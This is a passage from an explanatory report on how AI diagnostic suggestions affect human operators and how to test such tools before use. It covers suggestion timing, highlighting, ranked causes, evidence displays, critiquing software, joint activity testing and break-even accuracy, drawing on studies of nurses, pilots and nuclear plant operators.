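This could satisfy both views. The GPs in the early group read why the patient had come before they saw the list, so they had probably begun to form ideas, but they hadn't yet asked any questions. Similarly, the pump operator would have recorded her own view but wouldn't yet have spent twenty minutes trying to confirm it.

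None of the studies described here tested the idea on working operators. The closest tested method is a "slow algorithm", which loads its advice while the user enters a decision. Fogliato and colleagues report that methods of this kind, which push people to think for themselves, improved performance and reduced reliance on AI in earlier experiments. People also took longer and became less willing to work with the AI. Those results came mainly from members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks, so trained operators might respond differently.

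The compromise would probably work better if the operator could write "don't know", because a forced guess about an unfamiliar fault could give her an anchor she wouldn't otherwise have. She may find her guess easier to abandon if she also names a reading that could prove it wrong, as in "check inlet pressure". The software could then show her line beside its suggestion and point out any disagreement, as in the trial with clinicians.

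The software should also never hold back urgent information. If an alarm requires immediate action, the software should show its suggestion without first asking the operator to write anything. In other cases, it could show the suggestion after a short time limit, even if she has written nothing. During a flood of alarms, she may type the same word every time just to clear the box, which would add work without any protective effect.

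## Whether to show evidence, several causes or one cause

Designers also have to choose what form a suggestion takes. For the pump, the software could highlight the low inlet pressure, list several possible causes, or give a clogged strainer as the only cause. One view is that highlighting is safest because it interferes least with the operator's judgement. A reading isn't an explanation, so she still has to think of one herself. Checking an irrelevant reading also takes her only a moment, whereas a wrong cause could lead her to make an unnecessary repair.

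An aviation experiment partly supports this view. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and a colleague had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which shows the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display, which shows what the pilot should do. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and unfamiliar icing conditions.

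The less directive display therefore reduced the harm from wrong information but didn't remove it. A description of the aircraft's condition is close to a diagnosis, so the experiment is better evidence of how naming a problem differs from recommending an action than of how showing data differs from naming a cause.

### Nurses with predictions and highlighted data

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran the closest test of highlighting. The 2025 experiment involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. For each patient, they saw a display of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details, and rated how concerned they were on a scale that ran up to 10. They worked under four conditions:

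- no help from AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- highlighted data, in which the software marked the readings relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the highlighted data.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which participants did well if they gave high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI predictions when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

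A decline of more than 100 per cent is possible because these figures measure changes in concern, not the number of right answers. Each change is a percentage of the gap between participants' ratings of emergency patients and other patients without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided nurses give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points. An improvement of 60 per cent would raise an emergency patient's rating by 2.4 points, to 9.4. A decline of 100 per cent would lower it by 4 points, to 3, the same rating that unaided nurses give to someone who doesn't need urgent care. A decline of 120 per cent would lower it to 2.2.

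The percentages describe the extremes, so they don't show how a tool would perform on an ordinary ward. Only a few of the ten patients can be at either extreme, so a different choice of patients might have changed the figures. Predictions could help on average despite the larger loss. If every prediction were either very good or very bad, with a typical gain of 60 per cent and a typical loss of 108 per cent, the gains would outweigh the losses once more than 64 per cent of predictions were good (108 ÷ 168). But this calculation treats all rating errors as equally serious, although overlooking an emergency is usually worse than checking a healthy patient.

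Highlighted data alone helped less than predictions when the algorithm was right and did less harm when it was wrong, according to AI Frontiers. This supports the view that highlighting leaves people freer. If highlighting halved both the gain and the loss, for example, the break-even point would still be 64 per cent. A hospital with a tool more accurate than that would then get half the average benefit, but its failures would be milder. That could be a sensible trade in a power plant, where one bad error can outweigh many small savings.

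Adding highlighted data to the predictions made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply when predictions were wrong, even when the data shown with them didn't support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that any effect of the annotations was "roundly overwhelmed" by it. *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), from the university's data analytics institute (TDAI), likewise concludes that explanations didn't consistently offset poor AI performance.

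Designers may not be able to rely on the evidence shown beside a named cause to expose mistakes. A pump operator who sees "worn impeller, 70 per cent" in a red bar might still accept a wrong diagnosis even though the software has also highlighted the inlet pressure.

Morey and colleagues found that participants didn't reliably recognise whether a prediction was right, and they think the software changed how people assessed the patients. The nurses' mistakes therefore don't seem to have come from laziness. Some of the algorithm's worst cases were easy for unaided nurses, yet nurses misjudged those too when they saw a misleading prediction.

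Most participants were students, though the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. The predictions also indicated how worried participants should be about the patient rather than what was wrong, so the experiment doesn't directly compare highlighting readings with naming a cause, the choice that designers of a diagnostic tool face.

### Ranked lists of causes

If a ranked list wrongly puts a worn impeller first, the actual cause, a clogged strainer, may still be second, where the operator can find it.

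A short list of causes can provide most of the benefit of a longer one. Suppose the software suggests five causes with chances of 60, 20, 5, 3 and 2 per cent. The operator needs ten minutes to check each cause shown, and if none is right, she needs another hour to find the cause herself. If the software shows only the top cause, the average diagnosis takes 34 minutes, ten for the check and 24 for the hour's search needed in 40 per cent of cases. Showing a second cause reduces the average to 26 minutes and a third to 25, but the fourth and fifth together save only about 20 seconds.

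These invented figures assume that she works down the list and judges every cause correctly. An operator who stops at the first plausible cause gains little from the others. The airline pilots who took the bad route to San Antonio had usually seen a better one, so seeing an alternative doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

A medical trial reported by RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, hints at the same problem. Participants with an AI diagnosis tool included the right diagnosis among their own three possibilities in 49.2 per cent of cases, compared with 39.2 per cent for those without the tool. They put the right diagnosis first in 33.3 per cent of cases, compared with 35.0 per cent for those without the tool. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial can't establish that the tool helped people list the right diagnosis but not put it first.

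Kim and Seong (2003), in *Strategy-Based Evaluation of Information Aids for the Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants*, compared a list of possible causes with other kinds of help. They randomly divided 24 graduate students into four groups and asked them to diagnose eight simulated faults, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. One group had no aid, and another had a list of alarms with the times they occurred. A third group had a list of possible faults, each with a score for how well it fitted. The last group had the same list and could click on a fault to see its expected symptoms.

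Kim and Seong interviewed the students after each diagnosis and analysed the results according to how they had reached it:

| How the student worked | Significant differences in diagnosis time |
|---|---|
| Proposed a fault, worked out its symptoms and looked for them | Faults with symptoms beat every other display |
| Compared the readings with remembered sets of symptoms | Faults with symptoms beat the plain list and no aid; alarms beat no aid |
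| Recognised a familiar pattern or traced the fault through the plant | None |

The paper reports no advantage for the plain list over no aid in any row. The expected symptoms probably helped because they showed students what to check next, whereas with only a name they had to work that out. But each group had only about six students, so differences within a row could partly reflect which students were in each group. The display may have affected how the students worked as well as how fast they were.

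The experiment also doesn't show whether the expected symptoms helped students avoid a wrong answer. Kim and Seong tested no wrong suggestions and report no accuracy figures. They counted opening fewer windows of plant data as better performance. Students may have opened fewer windows because they searched efficiently, but they would also have done so if they trusted the list without checking it.

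The scores in the list came from a method developed for MYCIN, an early medical diagnosis program. When two rules support the same cause with scores of 0.6 each, the method combines them as 0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84. The result isn't a probability, and the scores of competing faults don't have to add up to 1. An operator who took 0.84 to mean an 84 per cent chance would be mistaken, particularly if both rules had used the same reading.

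Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a screen that shows one diagnosis first and a list of alternatives on request. A yellow panel shows the most likely abnormal state and the number of the procedure for handling it. Selecting the panel reveals other candidates with their confidence levels, and picking one changes the rest of the screen to match. The screen also shows the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically, and a plant diagram uses red, orange and yellow to mark the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis.

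Cho and Lee describe this as offering candidates rather than a single confirmed diagnosis. But the operator sees only one named state until she asks for the others, so the design could anchor her much as showing a single cause would. The coloured diagram won't necessarily correct this, because it shows which parts of the plant influenced the software's answer and so will probably omit anything the software missed.

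Another panel offers a better check by listing the conditions that the plant's written procedure requires and marking each one true or false. For a worn impeller in the pump example, "outlet pressure low" and "flow low" would be true, but "inlet pressure normal" would be false. The operator could see the contradiction at a glance, and the software couldn't leave it out, because the procedure sets the conditions in advance. Cho and Lee haven't yet tested the screen with operators, but they plan to do so on a plant simulator.

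### Evidence for and against each cause

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that in many important decisions, software shouldn't recommend an answer. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the software supplies the evidence for and against it. The person can then ask about another hypothesis and compare the two.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, and that its asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

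Miller would often withhold the percentages that accompany a ranked list, because people may fixate on the likeliest option just as they fixate on a recommendation. He also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. For them, a way to test the explanation they already have may be more useful than a long list.

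One way to calculate the evidence is to take the logarithm of a reading's likelihood ratio for one cause against the others:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{this cause})}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{another cause})}$$

A positive weight supports the cause and a negative one counts against it. With base-10 logarithms, a weight of 1 means the reading is ten times as likely under this cause as under the alternatives.

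Suppose the pump has three equally likely problems. Low flow accompanies 90 per cent of worn impellers and clogged strainers but only 5 per cent of faulty pressure sensors. Low inlet pressure accompanies 90 per cent of clogged strainers and 5 per cent of the other two problems. All three are equally likely to produce the low outlet reading that started the investigation. The weights are then:

| Reading | Worn impeller | Clogged strainer | Faulty sensor |
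|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet pressure low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow low | +0.28 | +0.28 | −1.26 |
| Inlet pressure low | −0.98 | +1.26 | −0.98 |

The outlet pressure has no weight because it doesn't favour any one cause over the others. An operator who suspects the impeller and asks for the evidence will see that the flow slightly supports her suspicion but the inlet pressure counts heavily against it.

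*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested displays based on these weights. The researchers asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a program's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges, also without an answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them.

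| Display | Gave the program's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when the program was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw the evidence for every price were much less likely to make the same errors as the program than those who saw its answer. They were also somewhat more likely to be wrong when the program was right. Showing only the evidence for the program's answer worked poorly, because participants often couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to support and relied on their own knowledge of houses.

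Which display is better depends on how often the program is right. Compared with a recommendation, showing evidence for every price lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points when the program was right. When the program was wrong, it raised accuracy by at most 20.6 points, since some people who avoided the program's wrong answer will have picked the other wrong one. Even with the full gain, the recommendation would produce more correct answers if the program was right more than 76 per cent of the time. If only half of the additional people who avoided the program's wrong answer found the right one, that threshold would fall to about 61 per cent.

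The researchers also scored people's confidence, with 0 for perfect judgement and higher scores for confident errors. The group with evidence for every price scored 0.27, slightly better than the other groups' 0.29 and 0.30. All three scored worse than the 0.25 a person would get by giving every answer 50 per cent confidence.

Balanced evidence can still mislead people when the program is wrong about what a reading means. Le and colleagues give an example of what they call "deceptive evidence". For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All participants chose medium, but the price was high. A plant operator could face the same problem whenever a fault produces readings that the software associates with something else.

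The program also treated the features of each house as independent, an assumption that is often false in a plant. If the product temperature rises only because the flow has fallen, the display could count the same evidence twice by giving the impeller a second weight of +0.28.

In a later experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), evidence for and against didn't improve decisions. Everyone who received evidence from the AI was slower, and many participants engaged with it only superficially. In the house experiment, by contrast, all three groups took about 18 minutes.

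Miller had anticipated that people might ignore evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and that weighing it would take more effort than reading a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes this extra mental effort. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent, important decisions when the person has time to explore. It would suit an engineer investigating an unusual satellite temperature better than a plant operator with ten minutes left to act.

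### Software that criticises the operator's diagnosis

Software can also check a diagnosis after the operator has made it. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes programs that review a user's proposed decision, point out risks and suggest alternatives.

The best-known test took place in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to identify which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack donated red cells. She tests the blood against several cell samples with known markers, then uses the pattern of reactions to rule out antibodies. The work resembles fault diagnosis because several antibodies can fit part of the pattern, and one can hide another.

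The Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, followed technologists' work on screen and commented when it detected an error. A checklist showed the expected steps, but technologists could usually choose the order and could override AIDA's criticism. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used AIDA with others who had no decision support in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*. Across four cases, those who used AIDA made significantly fewer misdiagnoses.

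Comparing a critiquing program with unaided work can't show whether criticism is better than other forms of help. A review of critiquing systems by DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, describes a study by Guerlain and colleagues that compared practitioners using a critiquing program with others using a program that did part of the analysis for them. On cases where the computer's knowledge was inappropriate, those using the partly automated program made more errors, whatever their level of competence.

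The reasons probably differed between users. Those who didn't know the computer's strategy may have lacked the knowledge to see that it didn't apply, while those who knew it well may have relied on the computer too much. The critiquing program also commented whenever it detected a mistake, so its users had more chances to learn what its knowledge did and didn't cover.

Criticism would suit the one-line hypothesis an operator might type while the software runs. If she enters "impeller?", the software could show that the inlet pressure is low, which a worn impeller doesn't explain. This objection is more specific than a rival diagnosis, and she can check it with one reading. The best trainee anaesthetists did something similar for themselves.

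But people can resist criticism. The DRDC review cites research in which people accepted information that suited their beliefs with little scrutiny and examined unwelcome information closely, sometimes until they had refuted it. This scrutiny helps an operator when the software is wrong, but it may also lead her to dismiss a useful warning when the software is right. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists rarely changed the answers they had already given.

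Timing is difficult too. Interrupting a person mid-thought can make her lose track, but a late warning may come after she has based other decisions on the mistake. DRDC cites advice that software should interrupt when a choice looks questionable and later choices are likely to depend on it. For the pump, that would be before the operator orders an impeller, not each time she opens the vibration plot. In one study of design software, repeated criticism annoyed experienced designers when they had broken a rule deliberately and explained why.

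An operator can also mistake the software's silence for approval of her diagnosis. If the software has no information about a fault, it may show no objection to a wrong diagnosis. She would then feel more confident even though the software had given her no evidence.

### Choosing which readings to show

Highlighting data can cause the same problem. In the nurse experiment, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results were on screen in every condition, so highlighting changed only their emphasis. This change alone improved participants' judgement in some cases and worsened it in others. A display that highlights the pump's vibration, motor current and flow, but not its inlet pressure, suggests an impeller fault without naming it.

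It can be reasonable for an operator to ignore readings that aren't highlighted. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the inlet pressure matters. The software normally highlights 90 per cent of the readings that matter and 10 per cent of those that don't. If it leaves the inlet pressure unmarked, the chance that this reading matters falls to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 0.05$$

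If she has little time, it would be sensible to look elsewhere. But if the fault is unfamiliar to the software, it may be no more likely to highlight relevant readings than irrelevant ones. In that case, the missing highlight isn't evidence either way, and the chance is still 30 per cent. She can't tell from the screen which situation she is in.

None of the highlighting studies described here measured how people dealt with readings that the software left unmarked. The nearest evidence comes from the British breast-screening experiment, in which readers looked less often and for less time at cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Morey and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented nuclear plant, where software filters out unimportant alarms and hides a slow fall in coolant pressure.

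Designers have to choose which readings to highlight, since nobody can display 80,000 satellite measurements at once. It is better to highlight readings that distinguish between the leading causes than readings that support the software's top-ranked cause, which will tend to confirm that cause rather than test it. In the pump example, low flow is equally likely with either cause, but low inlet pressure is 18 times as likely with a clogged strainer as with a worn impeller. The display should therefore show inlet pressure first, even if the flow has moved further from normal.

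This rule works only if the true cause is among those the software is considering. For other faults, operators need a standard set of important readings that stays on screen whatever the software suggests. The software could also list relevant readings that it couldn't obtain or didn't examine. In the case of the deleted software image, the engineers could have learned from such a list that ARGUS had no access to the company's Amazon account.

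## How to test a suggestion feature before operational use

A plant manager can't learn from experiments on nurses, pilots or radiologists how a tool will affect her own operators. She has to test it with them, because testing the software alone leaves out what people do with its answers. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a program that classified thyroid lumps more accurately than radiologists did. But the estimated reduction in biopsies came from simulated decisions, so it doesn't show that doctors using the program would order fewer. Li and Wang argue that evaluators should compare the existing workflow with and without the AI, through to the decisions clinicians make.

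### Four stages of testing

A backtest, like the one Meta ran, tests the software alone on past cases. A joint test compares people working with the software to people working without it. Two further stages run alongside or within live operations.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | The software diagnoses past faults | How often it is right, and on which faults | How operators respond |
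| Joint test | Operators diagnose simulated faults with and without it | Whether it helps or misleads them on each kind of case | How often each kind of case will arise in service |
| Silent running | The software works on live data, but operators don't see its answers | Accuracy on real faults, false alarms, delays, gaps in the data | How operators respond |
| Limited use | A few operators use it on a restricted range of faults | Effects on real work | Harm too rare to appear in a short trial |

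Zhao and colleagues describe a similar sequence for computer services, with five stages: fixed data sets, replays of past incidents, a closed copy of the system, read-only operation during live incidents, and narrow, reversible use in production. They insist that claims about a tool should not go beyond what the most advanced stage tested can support. For example, a user study shows that people use a tool, but only a planned comparison in live service shows that outcomes improve. The sequence here adds the joint test because none of their stages compares operators with and without the tool on the same faults.

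The backtest should count the cases where the software gave no answer. If it answers 40 of 100 incidents and gets 36 right, its accuracy is 90 per cent on the incidents it answered but only 36 per cent overall. The backtest also gives the testers a set of the software's real mistakes, which they will need for the joint test.

Silent running can start during the joint test because it affects nobody. It is also the last chance to collect an independent record of causes. Once operators see the suggestions, they may log a wrong one as the official cause, and the software will then appear to have been right.

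Silent running yields few test cases because serious faults are rare. A plant with two a month would have 24 in a year. If the software got 19 of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 91 per cent, which may be too wide a range to decide whether to switch it on.

A buyer can do some of this testing before paying. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes hospitals testing products in trial installations and on clinical scenarios they have written themselves. According to the same paper, a mismatch between the software and the local setting can introduce new safety risks.

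For limited use, the manager might choose one shift team and a kind of fault that leaves plenty of time to recover. If she picks at random the days on which suggestions appear, she also gets a fair comparison between days with and without them, which a before-and-after figure can't provide. She should keep a way to switch the tool off at once.

She should also write down the rule for withdrawing the tool before the first day, while nobody has a failure to explain away. One possible rule is to suspend it after any harmful event in which an operator followed a wrong suggestion, or if five or more suggestions in any block of 20 are wrong. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as the manager expects, a block has a 4 per cent chance of meeting the second condition. If the error rate has risen to 30 per cent, the chance is 76 per cent.

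Zhao and colleagues would also monitor how often the software declines to answer, how often people override it, and how many incidents fall outside the approved range. A fall in overrides is hard to interpret because it could mean that the suggestions have improved or that operators have stopped checking them. The manager could find out which only by running another simulator session that includes some wrong suggestions.

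Some problems will appear only once the feature is in use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that rare failures often come from subtle interactions that are hard to anticipate, and cites an argument for continuing to look for them during operation.

### Three rules for a joint test

After their experiment with nurses, Morey, Rayo and Woods proposed three rules in AI Frontiers for testing AI in safety-critical work:

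1. Test the software together with the people who will use it. Neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from a tool or recover from its mistakes.
2. Use a range of hard cases on which the software does well, struggles and fails, and examine each group separately.
3. Don't rely on patching the faults that the test exposes. Some will remain undiscovered, and a patch can introduce new ones, so the test should also help people to recognise and recover from failures.

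The group has followed these rules since 2020 in a method it calls joint activity testing. Every technology it tested had looked impressive on its own, and every joint test revealed significant weaknesses. This is the group's own summary, and it doesn't list the products, but it suggests that a good backtest guarantees little.

Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method increases the difficulty step by step so that testers can anticipate scenarios they haven't tried. For the pump, the easiest level might be a clogged strainer with every sensor working. The next could remove the inlet pressure reading, and the hardest could add a second fault and a flood of alarms. Suppose operators with the software diagnose 95, 90 and 45 per cent of faults correctly at the three levels, and operators without it 85, 75 and 65 per cent. The averages are close, at 77 and 75 per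 cent, but at the hardest level the aided group's score drops by half, to 20 percentage points below the unaided group's.

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls this kind of collapse brittleness and plots performance against difficulty to find where it begins. The plot gives a warning about cases somewhat harder than those tested, but it is less informative about a fault that is difficult for a new reason, such as a sensor that shows a believable but false value.

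### Which cases to include

A joint test needs five kinds of case: the suggestion is right, partly right, wrong or absent, or the alarm is false. Partly right suggestions may be common. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 76 per cent of answers named a correct service but only 21 per cent gave the complete set of root causes.

The table shows invented results for the pump, as the percentage of cases that operators diagnosed correctly.

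| Suggestion | Example | Without software | With software | Share of cases in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Strainer is clogged, software names it | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Partly right | Strainer is clogged and a seal leaks, software names only the strainer | 65% | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong | Strainer is clogged, software names the impeller | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Absent | Strainer is clogged, software shows nothing | 60% | 50% | 5% |
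| No fault | A colleague has slowed the pump as planned, software names the impeller | 85% | 70% | 15% |

If the testers used equal numbers of each kind, the software would appear to lower accuracy from 68 to 63 per cent. Weighted by how often each kind arises in service, the same results show a rise from 70 to 78 per cent. Neither average shows that operators did worse in three of the five groups, so the report should give every row and state the source of the final column. Silent running is the best source, which is another reason to start that stage early.

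In test cases without a suggestion, the aided operators should still have the software running on screen. They may take the lack of a suggestion as a sign that nothing is wrong, an omission error that wouldn't arise if the testers switched the software off. Some of these cases should have causes that aren't on the software's list, or several possible causes that can't be distinguished using the available data. Zhao and colleagues regard passing such a case to a person as a correct result.

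Each operator should work with the software on some faults and without it on others. Every fault should appear with the software for half the operators and without it for the rest, so that neither condition gets the easier faults. Nobody should see the same fault twice. The order of the two conditions should also vary between operators, so that practice doesn't favour the tool, as it may have done in the 2017 trial with British GPs.

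The wrong suggestions should be mistakes the software made in the backtest, because invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The wrong suggestions should also come after a run of correct ones, as they usually would in service. If half the suggestions are wrong, operators may soon become suspicious and check them more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift.

### What to record

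Accuracy alone won't explain why a tool helps or harms, so the testers should record six things.

| Measure | How to record it | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Scorers who don't know which operators had the software compare each answer with the known fault | Decide beforehand what counts as partly correct |
| Time | Time to the first action and time to the correct diagnosis | A quick wrong answer isn't a saving |
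| Data opened | A log of each reading the operator opens, especially any that contradicts the suggestion | She may open a plot without taking it in |
| Alternatives considered | Causes the operator lists at a set time | Being asked may make her think of more |
| Recovery | Whether she doubts a wrong suggestion, finds the real cause and acts in time | Score the three steps separately |
| Harm | Damaged equipment, lost product, limits crossed, unnecessary repairs | Too rare to measure well in a small test |

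Zhao and colleagues list very short reviews and little inspection of the evidence as signs of automation bias. A log of the data each operator opens can reveal both. A pump operator who accepts "worn impeller" in 15 seconds without opening the inlet pressure reading has made a different mistake from one who studies the reading and explains it away.

Recording each step of operators' recovery from wrong suggestions shows what needs fixing. Suppose operators receive 40 wrong suggestions. They doubt 28 of them, find the real cause in 20 of those cases, and act in time in 14. In the 12 cases where operators didn't doubt the suggestion, a clearer display of contradictory readings might have helped. In another eight, they doubted the suggestion but had no better idea, so a list of other causes might have been more useful. In the last six, they found the cause too late to act in time, and an earlier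 suggestion or a quicker check could have given them more time.

### Break-even accuracy

Once the joint test has measured the gain from a right suggestion and the loss from a wrong one, the manager can work out how accurate the software has to be. Let p be the share of suggestions that are right, G the average gain from a right one and L the average loss from a wrong one. The tool breaks even when pG = (1 − p)L, which gives

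$$p = \frac{L}{G + L}$$

In the nurse experiment, the gains were 53 to 67 per cent and the losses 96 to 120 per cent. The most favourable pair gives 96 ÷ (67 + 96) = 0.59, and the least favourable gives 120 ÷ (53 + 120) = 0.69. An early-warning tool with these effects would have to be right 59 to 69 per cent of the time to break even. This is only an illustration, because the figures describe the extremes. The break-even point for ordinary predictions could be higher or lower.

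The calculation also gives equal weight to losses and gains of the same size. If the hospital considers each loss three times as serious, perhaps because an overlooked emergency can kill, L triples and the range becomes 81 to 87 per cent. If losses are ten times as serious, the range becomes 93 to 96 per cent. Organisations can therefore have good reason to make different decisions about a tool based on the same test results.

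For equipment, it may be easier to put a cost on the harm directly. In an earlier example, a right suggestion saved 30 minutes and a wrong one wasted 20, so the break-even point was 40 per cent. Now suppose that a wrong suggestion sometimes leads the operator to damage the pump, and that the damage costs as much as 2,400 minutes of lost production.

| Added chance of damage after a wrong suggestion | Average loss from a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
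|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 40% |
| 1% | 44 minutes | 59% |
| 5% | 140 minutes | 82% |
| 10% | 260 minutes | 90% |

A small chance of damage quickly outweighs the delay. Many people would refuse to convert a death or serious injury into minutes at all. For those harms, the manager can set a separate limit on the chance of harm that applies no matter how much time is saved.

### What thirty clean trials prove

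A joint test may produce no harmful outcomes, and it would be easy to conclude that there is no danger. Suppose operators receive wrong suggestions in 30 independent trials and never cause any damage. If the true chance of damage is r, the chance of 30 clean trials in a row is (1 − r)<sup>30</sup>. The largest r that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, makes that chance 5 per cent:

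$$(1 - r)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

The true rate could therefore be nearly 10 per cent. The manager can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials.

That is too much uncertainty to decide whether to use the tool on the pump. If wrong suggestions add no risk of damage, the tool breaks even when it is right 40 per cent of the time, but if each adds a 9.5 per cent chance of damage, it must be right 89 per cent of the time. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time could therefore be well worth having or clearly harmful. It breaks even if a wrong suggestion adds a 4.2 per cent chance of damage, so the manager would need 71 trials without damage to rule out a higher rate. She would need 299 to rule out a rate above 1 per cent.

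Trials are also rarely independent. If ten operators each face three wrong suggestions, a careless operator may be misled by all three and a careful one by none. With a correlation of 0.3 between the same operator's results, the 30 trials carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 15 per cent. If all the operators receive the same wrong suggestion, the result may apply only to that mistake, however many people take part.

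### Objections to joint testing

According to AI Frontiers, joint tests need careful planning and expertise, and they take much longer than running an algorithm on stored data. Keeping wrong suggestions realistically rare makes the tests longer still. If the software is right nine times in ten and the test keeps that proportion, 30 wrong suggestions require 300 aided cases. At 20 minutes each, those cases take 100 hours of operators' time, not counting any unaided cases. Making half the suggestions wrong cuts the total to 20 hours but makes operators more wary.

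Testing is easier to justify early on, when a bad design is easy to change. Developers can show operators a rough screen with a few real mistakes the feature made in the backtest, long before they connect it to a plant. Morey, Rayo and Woods are working on software to help write test cases and evaluate early prototypes, and on a simpler method of analysis for people with little statistical training.

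There may also be too few operators for a test. The Ohio State nurse study had 462 participants because it was part of a course exercise, but most of the laboratory's other projects had 20 to 30, according to Ohio State University. A satellite may have only a dozen controllers. Operators from similar sites can enlarge the sample, and trainees can take part in early rounds. The final round needs people who will use the tool, because experience affected how well the radiologists resisted wrong advice.

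Small tests are still useful because they are much better at finding a common danger than at ruling out a rare one. If wrong suggestions cause damage 30 per cent of the time, even ten trials have a 97 per cent chance of showing damage at least once. A bad result from a dozen controllers can be enough to stop a project, but a good result only justifies moving to the next stage.

Critics can also object that simulated faults are artificial, because operators expect trouble in a simulator and know that nobody will be hurt. Testers can reduce the expectation of trouble by including the cases in regular training, with long quiet periods and ordinary tasks in between. Recorded telemetry from real faults would look more realistic, but it can't respond to the operator's actions. If she starts the standby pump, the recorded pressure keeps falling. Testers therefore need a simulator that reacts, and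 they need the later stages to find out whether operators behave in it much as they do on shift.

Evidence from live use remains scarce even in medicine, which has more of it than most fields. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two of them evaluated nurses working with AI in live care.

### When to test again

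A joint test applies to one version of the software, in one place, with one group of people. If the supplier replaces the language model a month later, the results may no longer hold. That is a good reason to track changes. Testing is still useful, because different changes call for repeating different parts of the test sequence.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or investigation program | Backtest and silent running, plus the joint test if the mistakes are of a new kind or much rarer |
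| Sensors added, replaced or lost | Backtest and silent running |
| New display, timing or confidence threshold | Joint test |
| Modified equipment or a new type of fault | All stages, starting with the affected faults |
| New staff, less staff or different training | Joint test |
| A harmful or surprising incident | Joint test with similar cases |

If the feature starts making fewer mistakes, that is a reason to repeat the joint test, because operators may check less when they rarely find an error. A new display is also a reason to repeat it, even if every answer stays the same, because the nurses' response to the solid red bar suggests that the display itself can affect how people respond.

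The sensors matter because software can fail on new inputs even when its code has not changed. Li and Wang describe a program that classified cells on 100 thyroid slides. It scored 0.978 on scanner images and 0.895 on smartphone images of the same slides, on a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Its developers recovered most of the loss by training it on more varied colours. Replacing a plant's pressure sensors could cause a similar drop without anyone thinking of it as a software change.

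Suppliers can also change a tool without renaming it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the interface an AI agent works through may change while the model's name and the benchmark stay the same. They recommend recording the versions, instructions, stored knowledge and permissions used in each test, and replaying representative failures after every update. If the data coverage changes or unsupported actions become more common, they would return the system to shadow mode until replays and limited live trials again support its use.

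If developers fix a tool only for the cases it failed, it will pass a replay of those cases but may be no safer on the rest. This limit of replaying old failures follows from the Ohio State group's third rule. Testers should keep some cases that the developers have never seen and replace them after use. They should also keep measuring how operators recover, which a software patch doesn't necessarily improve.

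### What rules and guidance require

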